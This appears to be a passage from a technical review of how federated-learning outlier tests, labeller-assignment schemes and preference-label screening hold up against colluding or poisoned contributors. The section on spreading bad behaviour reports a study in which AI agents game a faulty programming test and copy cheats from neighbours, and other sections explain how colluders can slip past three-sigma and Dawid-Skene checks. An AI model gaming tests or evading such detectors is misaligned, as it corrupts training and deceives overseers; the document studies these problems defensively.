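Some distributed projects have no coordinator, and each contributor combines its values with those of a few neighbours. Whether such a network can withstand colluders depends on how many there are and on who is linked to whom. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) worked out the conditions under which a rule much like the trimmed mean can withstand them. The rule is designed for networks in which no honest node has more than F bad neighbours. At each step, a node discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own value.

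If no honest node has more than F bad neighbours, the honest nodes' values stay within their starting range in any network. Getting all honest nodes to agree on one value is harder. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four, where each node is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. The nodes in one group all start at one value, and those in the other group all start at a different value. With F = 2, each node discards the two values it receives from the other group, so its own value never changes. The groups never agree, even with no attackers and even though splitting the network in two would require removing five nodes.

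LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least r neighbours outside that group. They prove that if no honest node has more than F attackers as neighbours, honest nodes will reach agreement in a (2F + 1)-robust network, and that guaranteeing agreement requires at least (F + 1)-robustness. The total number of attackers can be large as long as this limit holds for every honest node.

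In a (2F + 1)-robust network, every node has at least 2F + 1 neighbours, so the bad ones are always in the minority. Even F = 1 requires three neighbours per node. Sen's simulated network would not have met this requirement, because a node in a corner of the square would have had only about two neighbours within radio range.

Checking whether an existing network is robust means examining every possible pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to do this for networks in general. It is easier to build a robust network, by starting with a small robust core and linking each new member to at least 2F + 1 existing members. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) uses the same definitions to design networks that are as robust as possible with the fewest links.

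Even with this guarantee, a single malicious node in a 14-node simulation could steer the others to any value between 0 and 1 by holding its own value there, though it could not push them outside their starting range. The guarantee also depends on F, and an attacker who can add fake nodes next to a chosen victim can exceed any F the designers assumed.

### Honest labellers in chosen panels

Whoever assigns the work may be able to steer a model without any poisoned labellers. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, give the example of two participants, Alice and Bob. Their past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely to call political answers unsafe. If Alice judges the health answer and Bob the political one, both answers are more likely to be labelled "unsafe" than if they swap tasks. Alice and Bob tell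 the truth and do the same amount of work either way.

The assigner has a lot of control over the results when panels are small. A theorem in the paper implies that 27 people can rank three answers so that, in each of the three possible pairs, 15 people prefer one answer and 12 prefer the other. If each person judges one pair and each pair gets nine judgments, an assigner who knows the rankings can produce either a 7–2 majority for the more popular answer or a 6–3 majority against it. The assigner can choose the winner of each pair separately, even though every judgment is truthful.

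In practice, an assigner has to guess how people will answer. Liu and colleagues tested such an assigner on recorded judgments of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. It knew each person's past judgments but not the new ones. It also had to keep each person's workload, the number of judges per response and the demographic mix of each panel unchanged. Every response got three judgments. In two of the four designs, 104 people judged three responses each, and in the other two, 144 people judged three or nine each.

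They then trained a language model on the results and counted how many new responses it flagged as unsafe. Compared with the average of six assignments that ignored past judgments, the steered assignment raised the share of flagged responses by between 5.0 and 63.1 percentage points:

| Design | Change in unsafe flags (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split of the data | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
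| 104 people, second split | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 144 people, three judgments each | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 people, nine judgments each | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The effect can be very large, but it isn't dependable. The interval for the last design includes zero, and an earlier comparison of that design with two other neutral assignments gave a change of −5.5 points. Models trained on different neutral assignments in that design also disagreed on about 13% of responses on average.

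A three-sigma test of the labellers would not help here, because nobody has lied. A better safeguard is to limit the assigner's choices. In a second task, people rated how hazardous traffic videos looked, and the researchers trained one model on an assignment chosen to raise the scores and another on an assignment chosen to lower them. The two models' scores differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. When a public rule that ignored past judgments determined half of the assignments, the gap fell to 2.8 points.

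### When bad behaviour spreads

The calculations so far treat the share of bad contributors as fixed. That share may grow if the contributors are AI agents that can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, and told them not to write code just to satisfy a particular test. Honest agents either accepted failing that test or pointed out the mistake, while cheating agents wrote code to pass it.

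In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12%.

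A network that starts with one bad agent in 256 can therefore pass the one-in-ten limit within a few rounds. Agents also pick up cheats from their neighbours, so the cheats cluster, and a local vote is more likely to have a bad majority than the random panels in the table.

How far this applies to AI training is uncertain. Gaming a faulty test differs from poisoning a model, and the agents in the networks all ran on the same OpenAI model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate cheat successfully in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

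In another experiment, cheating still spread even though an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat there went on to cheat. A detector that expels a bad agent may therefore also have to hide that agent's work from the others.

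## Whether honest training updates are close to Gaussian

Even without colluders, the test can flag honest contributors, either by chance or because their data are unusual. The false-alarm rate of one in 370 holds only if honest submissions are Gaussian. Measurements suggest that the random noise in a contributor's updates is often close to Gaussian, though less so in language models. The differences between contributors with different data are not close to Gaussian, and they can cause the test to flag the same honest people in nearly every round.

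### Testing the same contributor many times

Even with perfectly Gaussian scores, an honest contributor has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent rounds (1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰) and a 93% chance in 1,000. A project with 100 honest contributors runs 10,000 tests in 100 rounds and should expect about 27 false alarms.

If the alarms are independent, wrongful expulsions are easy to make rare. Expelling contributors only after a third alarm cuts an honest contributor's risk of expulsion over 100 rounds from 24% to 0.3%. Alternatively, raising the cut-off to 3.9 standard deviations cuts the chance of any false alarm over those rounds to about 1%.

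The higher cut-off works only if the distribution is still Gaussian that far from the mean. The Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, puts 0.4% of its values beyond 3.9σ, about 40 times as many as the Gaussian. An honest contributor with Laplace scores would still have a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over 100 rounds.

### Limits that hold for any distribution

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the values in any distribution with a finite standard deviation lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. For k = 3, this gives the one-in-nine limit (11.1%) mentioned earlier. For distributions with a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the limit to 4/(9k²), which is 4.9% for k = 3.

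| Distribution of honest scores | Share at or beyond 3σ | Chance of a false alarm in 100 independent rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 24% |
| Laplace | 1.4% | 76% |
| Any with a single peak | At most 4.9% | At most 99.4% |
| Any with a finite standard deviation | At most 11.1% | Nearly 100% |

The last two rows are worst cases. They show how much protection remains if the Gaussian assumption fails completely, but they don't predict the actual rate. The rate reaches 11.1% only if eight-ninths of the scores equal the mean and the rest are split evenly between two points exactly 3σ above and below it, which is very unlikely for honest updates.

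For a test that flags only high scores, the limit is 10%. Colluders can escape detection at the same fraction, because the worst case for both calculations is a tenth of the group sharing one extreme value.

Neither inequality applies to a test based on the median and median absolute deviation (MAD). Just under half of all contributors can be any number of MADs from the median, because the MAD depends only on the closer half. Using the median and MAD to protect the test from colluders therefore removes the 11.1% limit on false alarms.

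### The noise in one contributor's updates

Contributors train on small random batches of examples, so their updates vary slightly from batch to batch. Researchers disagree about the shape of this noise. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that it was far from Gaussian in every configuration tested and that larger batches made very little difference. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) attributes the heavy tails to batches that were too small, and reports that the noise became more Gaussian as batches grew. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) examined the noise with four methods and found tails between those of the Gaussian and the lognormal, a skewed distribution with moderately heavy tails.

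Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) measured gradients in two ways. Across all parameters at one training step, a few gradients were huge and most were tiny, with a heavy "power-law" tail in 81.8% of steps. Across many steps for a single parameter, the gradients were Gaussian for 66.8% of parameters and had a power-law tail for none. The second measurement is closer to a three-sigma test, which compares different contributors on the same quantity.

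Yang, Qiu and Liu (2022), in *Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed" with Potentially Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning*, divided CIFAR-10 among 100 contributors and estimated the tail index α of the contributors' updates. The share of values beyond a distance x falls roughly as 1/x^α, so extreme values are more common when α is smaller. They found α below 1.15 in every setting, and the tails were heavier when contributors' data differed more.

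With α at 1.15, doubling the distance from the centre makes extreme values only 2.2 times rarer, whereas going from 3σ to 6σ in a Gaussian distribution makes them more than a million times rarer. An α below 2 also implies an infinite standard deviation, so even Chebyshev's inequality fails. However, Yang and colleagues adapted their estimation method from earlier research that had found heavy tails, and *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* argues that such research measured the spread across parameters. Yang and colleagues' finding that tails grow heavier as data become more varied is more persuasive than their exact value of α.

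Language models seem to have noisier training than image models. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-style model on web text. They found that the gradient noise at the start of training had heavier tails than a Gaussian for the randomly chosen parameters they plotted. They link heavy tails in language training to Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare. They also found that the noise grew in proportion to the gradient, so a σ measured early in training could be wrong later. These measurements come from ordinary training by a single developer. A contributor who takes many steps before sending an update will average out some of the noise.

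### What averaging can and cannot remove

Han and colleagues justified CustodianFL with the central limit theorem, which is a good argument for this kind of noise. If a single example's gradient for some parameter has a standard deviation of 10, the average over 100 examples has a standard deviation of 1 and is usually much closer to Gaussian. Averaging 10,000 examples reduces the standard deviation to 0.1.

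But averaging doesn't change the value the noise scatters around. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) separates an honest contributor's deviation from the overall average into two parts. The inner deviation comes from which examples the contributor happened to draw, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. The outer deviation comes from the difference between the contributor's data distribution and everyone else's, and it stays the same however many examples the contributor uses.

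Averaging over more examples can therefore make an honest contributor look more suspicious. If a hospital's patients shift its average gradient by 8 standard deviations of noise with 100 examples, the same shift is 80 standard deviations with 10,000.

Averaging over parameters has the same effect. In the earlier calculation for CustodianFL, honest contributors' distances were typically about 89, with a standard deviation of 0.7, in units of one parameter's standard deviation. If unusual but honest data shift every parameter by a quarter of its standard deviation, far too little to notice in any one parameter, the squared distance rises by one-sixteenth. The distance becomes 91.8, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the typical distance. Real parameters tend to move together, so honest distances vary more than this calculation assumes and the shift would be less conspicuous. Even so, when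 honest distances vary little, unusual honest data stand out as well as attacks.

### How honest contributors differ

Bao and He also worked out the pattern of outer deviations when contributors have different mixes of the same classes. Suppose contributors train a model to recognise cats, dogs and birds. A contributor with only cat pictures sends, on average, the pure "cat" gradient, and one with 60% cats and 40% dogs sends 0.6 times the cat gradient plus 0.4 times the dog gradient. Honest updates therefore scatter around points in a triangle with a pure class at each corner. With more classes, the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in more dimensions. For the ten digits of MNIST, Bao and He found that most of the variation among honest gradients lay in nine dimensions, as the theory predicts.

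If every contributor holds a single class, the distribution of updates is very different from a bell curve. All the updates lie near the corners and none lies near the average, where a Gaussian would be densest. A rule that selects the largest cluster picks one corner, and the model then learns to give the same answer for every input.

In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance without any attackers. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 contributors, trained for 200 rounds and plotted the updates from six randomly chosen rounds. A dense group of honest updates lay to one side of the average honest update, which is the direction training should follow. Their plotting method preserves which updates are neighbours but not the distances between them, so the plots show that the updates are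 lopsided but not by how many standard deviations.

Standard robust rules do badly on such data. Varma, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *LEGATO*, trained digit classifiers with 25 contributors. Krum and the median worked despite four attackers who sent random numbers, as long as the contributors had random samples of all ten digits. When each contributor had only one digit, both rules performed poorly with or without an attack. Varma and colleagues conclude that the rules could not distinguish attackers from honest contributors with different data. Shrestha and Joshi's screen, described earlier, also rejected more honest updates when contributors' data varied more.

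*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) studies contributors who fine-tune language models such as Llama 3.1, and reports that honest and malicious updates formed separable patterns across four combinations of datasets. Updates can be separable even if neither group is Gaussian. However, the paper's detector learns from labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, while a three-sigma test has to estimate what is normal from the contributors' unlabelled updates.

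### A worked example with an honest minority

Suppose all contributors are honest, but 5% have unusual data. The scores of that 5% are centred on 8, and the other contributors' scores are centred on 0. Within each group, scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

1. The overall mean is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4.
2. The variance is 1 (the noise within groups) plus 0.95 × 0.05 × 8² = 3.04 (the gap between groups). The total is 4.04, so the standard deviation is 2.01.
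3. A typical member of the minority is (8 − 0.4)/2.01, or 3.8, standard deviations above the mean.

A three-sigma test flags about 94% of the minority in each round and almost nobody else. The overall false-alarm rate is 4.7%, 17 times the rate for Gaussian updates. Waiting for three alarms would not help the minority, because most of them would reach three within three or four rounds.

Using the median and MAD makes this worse. The median is 0.07 and the scaled MAD is 1.06, close to the true spread within the majority. A typical member of the minority is now 7.5 scaled MADs from the median, so the test flags nearly all of the minority in every round.

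| Minority's share of contributors | Distance in standard deviations from the mean | Distance in scaled MADs from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 4.0 |

In the plain test, a minority of 10% inflates σ enough to avoid being flagged, just as a group of colluders would. The repaired test removes that protection and still flags a typical member when the minority makes up 30% of contributors. No cut-off can reliably separate this minority from attackers, because attackers could send exactly the same scores. The lower bound on error described earlier rests on the same fact.

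### Who bears the cost

Contributors with rare data are the most likely to be flagged, and a project can lose their data without gaining much security. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Touat and others that classical robust methods can filter out honest contributors with statistically rare data, particularly those from minority groups. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) note that when contributors hold different mixes of classes, defences often misclassify honest outliers as malicious and miss carefully designed attacks.

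Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this harm. If the finished model is 30 percentage points less accurate for 5% of users, average accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on fairness and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the intended field of use. Taik and colleagues also criticise researchers for treating protection of the system as protection of its users.

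*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), a recent detector for language models, uses only the changes each contributor made to the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. It measures these changes against the median and MAD of the latest updates from all the contributors seen so far. If the current round's contributors seem to form two groups, it discards the group further from the median. An honest minority with distinctive data could form such a group and be discarded.

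They trained three small language models from scratch with 200 contributors, 20 of whom took part in each round. The table gives the models' perplexity when the data was unevenly divided and there were no attackers. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model and text | Plain average | FedLNS | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, Wikipedia articles | 1,211 | 1,226 | 1,350 |
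| BERT-style, Shakespeare | 576 | 644 | 950 |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow posts | 215 | 216 | 222 |

Screening barely raised perplexity on Stack Overflow posts but raised it by 12% on Shakespeare. Some of that increase may be chance, since each figure averages only three runs and FedLNS had a perplexity of 577 on Shakespeare when 10% of contributors were poisoned. The median raised perplexity much more on the same text. With 40% poisoned, FedLNS had the lowest perplexity of the seven methods on all three models, so a trainer who expects a large attack may find the increase acceptable.

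### Comparing like with like

One way to address this problem is to compare contributors only with others who have similar data. If the minority in the worked example were tested separately, the test would use a centre of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and its members would no longer look unusual.

The trainer first has to know who belongs in which group. If contributors describe their own data, attackers can claim to belong to whichever group suits them. If the trainer forms groups from the updates, attackers who send similar updates get a group of their own. Small groups also weaken the test. In a project with 100 contributors, the minority has only five members, so none of them can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the group's mean. Three colluders would also form a majority of that group.

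Bao and He avoid separate groups by giving the server a few examples of each class. The server uses them to estimate the corners of the simplex, then works out which mix of classes would explain each update. It accepts a contributor whose data appear to be 100% cats, since that is a possible mix, but rejects one whose update implies 150% cats and −50% dogs. This method keeps honest contributors with unusual mixes, but it requires some trusted data. It also assumes that contributors differ only in their mix of classes (or of some other shared ingredients).

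The number of attackers this approach can tolerate depends on the smallest group. Suppose 100 honest contributors each hold data from one of ten classes, with ten contributors per class. Ten attackers could imitate a new class and take the place of a real one, so the server can tolerate at most nine. That is about 8% of all 109 contributors, far below the one-half limit for contributors with similar data.

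### Averaging random groups first

Another response is to average contributors' updates in random groups before testing them, as the bucketing method described earlier does. Each group mixes people with different data, so the group averages differ less than the individual updates do.

Pairs are too small to help in the worked example. A pair with one minority member averages 4, which is still 4.8 scaled MADs from the median of all pairs. The test would flag nearly 10% of pairs, and most of those would include someone from the majority.

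Groups of ten work much better. A group with one minority member averages 0.8, which is less than one scaled MAD from the median. Only groups with three or more minority members typically exceed three scaled MADs, and they make up about 1% of all groups.

However, larger groups make attacks easier. If 100 contributors form ten groups, five attackers can contaminate up to five of them, which is enough to defeat a median. Averaging in groups also makes it harder to identify an attacker, because each alarm covers a group of ten, most of whom may be honest.

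## Whether preference labels can be tested this way

A single preference label, unlike an update, gives the test almost nothing to measure, so a developer has to test each labeller's record over many pairs. This works well against people who click at random, but much less well against someone who reverses a minority of labels, because an honest person with unusual tastes can have the same record.

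### Why one label cannot be an outlier

Suppose a share p of labellers prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Everyone who chose B is p below the mean, which in standard deviations is

p/√(p(1 − p)) = √(p/(1 − p)).

This exceeds three only when p is above 90%. In a panel of five, a lone dissenter is two standard deviations from the mean, or 1.79 with the slightly larger σ used earlier for small groups. As with updates, the test can't flag anyone in a group of ten or fewer.

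Larger panels don't solve the problem. If 92% of people honestly prefer A, the test flags the other 8%, who are just as honest. If opinion is split 60–40, the test misses poisoned labellers who choose the less popular answer, because they are only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean.

### Testing a labeller's record

The test can be applied to how often each labeller agrees with the others. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports agreement among 16 experts who compared research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. So when two experts agreed, the third agreed with them about 81% of the time (57.8/71.4).

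A developer could use that figure as follows:

1. Take 100 pairs on which two other labellers agree, and count how often the labeller under test agrees with them. An honest labeller should do so about 81 times.
2. The standard deviation of this rate is √(0.81 × 0.19/100), or 3.9 percentage points, so the three-sigma cut-off is about 69%.
3. Each label that a poisoned labeller reverses has a 19% chance of matching the other two instead of 81%. Reversing a share r of labels lowers the expected agreement rate to 0.81 − 0.62r.
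4. This rate reaches the cut-off when r is 19%. A labeller who reverses that share has about an even chance of being caught.

The cut-off rises as labellers judge more pairs, but only if honest labellers are all equally likely to agree with their peers. The table also covers the case where their underlying rates of agreement vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

| Pairs judged | Cut-off if honest rates are equal | Share of labels reversed to reach it | Cut-off if honest rates differ | Share of labels reversed to reach it |
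|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 19% | 62% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 6% | 66% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 2% | 66% | 24% |

As with updates, more data averages out chance variation but not differences between honest labellers. If those differences are five points, a labeller could reverse 24% of labels before reaching the cut-off, even with an unlimited record.

Someone who chooses at random is much easier to catch. Their expected agreement rate is 50%, and after 50 pairs they have a 98% chance of falling below the cut-off if all honest contributors have the same agreement rate.

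The five-point figure is only an illustration, but honest labellers do differ. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people compared images in pairs, and the correlation between each person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. Some labellers never declared a tie, while one declared ties for about a quarter of pairs. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

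Agreement also depends on the subject. The 16 experts agreed more on law than on the arts. If two people guessing would agree half the time, the experts' chance-corrected scores correspond to raw agreement of about 75% on law and 67% on the arts. Suppose a developer compares each labeller with one other person over 1,000 pairs and sets the cut-off at 67.1%, three standard deviations below the overall agreement rate of 71.4%. An honest labeller who received only arts questions would fall below that cut-off about 40% of the time.

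Taking σ from the labellers' own scores would bring back masking. In a group of 16, two labellers with equally bad scores would hide each other from a three-sigma test.

### Estimating the answers and the labellers together

An agreement rate gives every peer equal weight, even though some are more reliable than others. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each labeller's reliability together. It assumes that every item has one true answer, which nobody observes, and that labellers make errors independently.

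For a choice between two answers, each labeller has two unknown rates. The rate α is the probability of choosing the first answer when it is truly better, and β is the probability of choosing the second when that one is better. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, set out the calculation:

1. For each pair, start with the share of labellers who chose the first answer. Treat this share, μ, as the probability that the first answer is better.
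2. Estimate each labeller's α as the total μ of the pairs on which they chose the first answer, divided by the total μ of all the pairs they judged. Estimate β in the same way for the second answer, using 1 − μ.
3. Let π be the average μ, which estimates how often the first answer is better.
4. Recalculate μ for each pair as πa/(πa + (1 − π)b). Here a is the probability of the panel's votes if the first answer is better, and b is their probability if the second is. Because errors are independent, each is the product of the individual labellers' probabilities.
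5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, whichever answer is better. The reliable one chooses the first answer and the others choose the second. The probability of these choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the first answer is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the second is. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote, the first now has an 80% chance of being better, so the method selects it despite the majority.

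Dawid and Skene's method can be clearly more accurate than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the two in a simulation with three, five or seven labellers per item. The method was six to seven percentage points more accurate, or 3.0 to 3.5 points when no labeller was adversarial. However, every simulated item had a true answer and every labeller voted independently, so the simulation met the method's assumptions.

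Colluders break the independence assumption. Suppose two attackers label honestly on most subjects and are estimated to be 95% accurate. They then give the same false answer on a pair they care about, while three honest labellers with accuracies of 80% give the right one. The honest votes give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 for the true answer, and the attackers' votes give odds of 19 × 19 = 361 to 1 against it. The method gives the true answer a probability of only 15%, although that answer would have won a majority vote.

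A dishonest majority can also reverse the method's conclusions. If three of five labellers always reverse their answers, the starting vote is usually wrong, and the method identifies the two honest labellers as the dishonest ones. Swapping every true answer and adjusting the error rates to match would fit the labels equally well, so collecting more labels cannot establish which version is right.

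A developer can address this by starting from trusted answers instead of the vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes this approach for two AI classifiers, with initial error rates set from 400 human labels.

### Scoring spammers

Raykar and Yu use the same two rates to define a spammer as somebody whose choices don't depend on the true answer. For such a person α = 1 − β, so they score each labeller by

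S = (α + β − 1)².

A perfect labeller scores 1 and a spammer scores 0. A labeller who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item scores 0.64.

The score detects a kind of spam that an agreement rate can miss. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are safe, a labeller who marks everything "safe" is right 90% of the time. But α + β − 1 is zero for that labeller, because one rate is 100% and the other is 0%.

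Raykar and Yu's score doesn't catch sabotage, however. A labeller who always reverses the true answer has α = β = 0 and scores 1, the same as a perfect labeller. Raykar and Yu designed it this way because a consistent liar is informative. Once the developer knows that a labeller consistently lies, that labeller's vote for the first answer is evidence for the second, and Dawid and Skene's method automatically treats it that way. To look for poison, a developer would have to check whether α + β − 1 is negative before squaring it.

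Raykar and Yu also built an algorithm, SpEM, that alternates between removing spammers and re-estimating the answers, without any known answers. It initially assumes that α + β − 1 is near zero for each labeller, then estimates from the data how strong that assumption should be. It removes labellers for whom the assumption remains strong. In tests on simulated and real data, SpEM was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer labellers.

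### When there is no true answer

All these calculations treat disagreement as error. That makes sense if the question is whether a product is an apple, but two people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is too long.

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method would treat the majority's taste as the truth and estimate that the minority is right only 10% of the time. It would therefore count a minority labeller's vote for a long answer as evidence for the short one. If three majority labellers choose the short answer and two minority labellers choose the long one, the five votes would combine to give odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of the short answer, even though about a third of individual choices favour long answers.

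The right way to treat disagreement depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that labellers can play:

- They may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, as when a developer asks which answer best fits company policy.
- They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes.
- They may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

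Coyne argues that checking whether labellers agree is reasonable when they extend the designers' judgments or give evidence about facts. It is "clearly out of place" when they report a community's views or exercise authority, because neither role requires people to agree. Coyne recommends splitting a labelling task into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. A developer could then test labellers' agreement on whether an answer is factually correct, but keep the full range of opinion on whether it is offensive.

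This is a strong argument against expelling someone only for being in the minority, but it does not give developers a way to recognise a poisoned labeller who claims to hold a minority view.

### Comparing labellers with themselves

Showing a labeller the same pair twice is one way to avoid penalising unusual tastes. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this approach with having an expert check the labels. They assume that a labeller judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest, and ask how many checks it takes to detect a low η.

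Expert checks work poorly when people are divided over which answer is better. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a careful labeller and a careful expert will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A labeller who is careful on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest will agree with the expert 56.4% of the time. The expert would have to check about 8,600 labels for this 1.6-point difference to equal three standard deviations. If 95% of people prefer one answer, the difference is 8.1 points and about 120 checks are enough.

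Liu and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the number of checked labels any test would need, even one based on how the whole population would divide on every pair. On three of four real datasets, telling good labellers from careless ones took between 100 and 500 checked labels per person. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could hire them to do the labelling instead.

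Showing a labeller the same pair twice avoids the problem because their taste doesn't have to match anyone else's. If careful people repeat their answer 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest will repeat theirs 86% of the time. With about 53 repeated pairs, that difference equals three standard deviations, however evenly the population is split.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways to pay labellers using these results, a bonus for passing a test and pay that rises steadily with the measured score. They judged both against an ideal in which the company could see directly how carefully labellers worked. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the gap from that ideal to about a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay, but only to slightly under half under the bonus. Expelling people at a three-sigma cut-off has the same drawback as the bonus,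 since it treats a labeller just above the line the same as one far above it.

However, their model covers careless labellers, not malicious ones. A saboteur who always chooses the worse answer will choose it again when shown the same pair. The table compares five labellers on the tests described so far, assuming that careful people repeat their choices 95% of the time. The spammer score is calculated using the choice two peers agree on as the true answer.

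| Labeller | Agreement with two agreeing peers | Spammer score | Same choice on repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with typical tastes | 81% | 0.38 | 95% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always chooses the worse answer | 19% | 0.38 | 95% |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | 60% | 0.04 | 95% |
| Reverses a third of pairs, and reverses them again when repeated | 60% | 0.04 | 95% |

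The last two rows are identical, so none of these statistics can distinguish an honest labeller who agrees with others 60% of the time from a poisoned one who reverses a third of the labels.

### What happens when inconsistent labellers are removed

Screening people for consistency can change what a model learns even when nobody is sabotaging the data. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets in which people rated chatbot conversations or requests from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, 16.7% of people's paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

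To measure inconsistency, they grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation across random sets of requests. A value near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the ratings varied.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They also simulated panels of five raters. Panels from the consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11.

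These figures show how much a filter can matter, but not that it improves the labels. The filter removed half of the raters, far more than a three-sigma test would, and removing a random half would have flipped some close verdicts. Ratings can also vary within a theme for good reason, since some requests about privacy are more harmful than others. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the reward model.

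They also found no separate group of bad raters. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, and age, politics and personality explained almost none of it. Carelessness didn't fully explain it either, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. A three-sigma test works best when there is a gap between good and bad contributors, which these raters did not show.

### How much filtering is enough

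Some filtering is still necessary, because spam also distorts the measured opinion. Suppose 40% of honest labellers consider an answer unsafe, but 15% of all labellers are spammers who mark everything "safe". The measured share falls from 40% to 34%. Filtering too aggressively can distort the result as much. If all 100 labellers are honest and a filter removes ten of the 40 who consider the answer unsafe, the share falls to 33%.

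In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off on two datasets that included known spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers (15%), rated 350 items for harmful language. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers (19%). The researchers ranked people with three common methods and removed those with the lowest scores. One measured how often people agreed with each other, another (CrowdTruth) also allowed for ambiguous items, and the third (MACE) estimated how often each person was spamming.

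The methods classified people most accurately when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. On the worker survey, no method was more accurate than removing nobody. When they removed more than about 5% of people, all the methods moved the average answer further from the honest group's average, because they were often removing honest people who disagreed.

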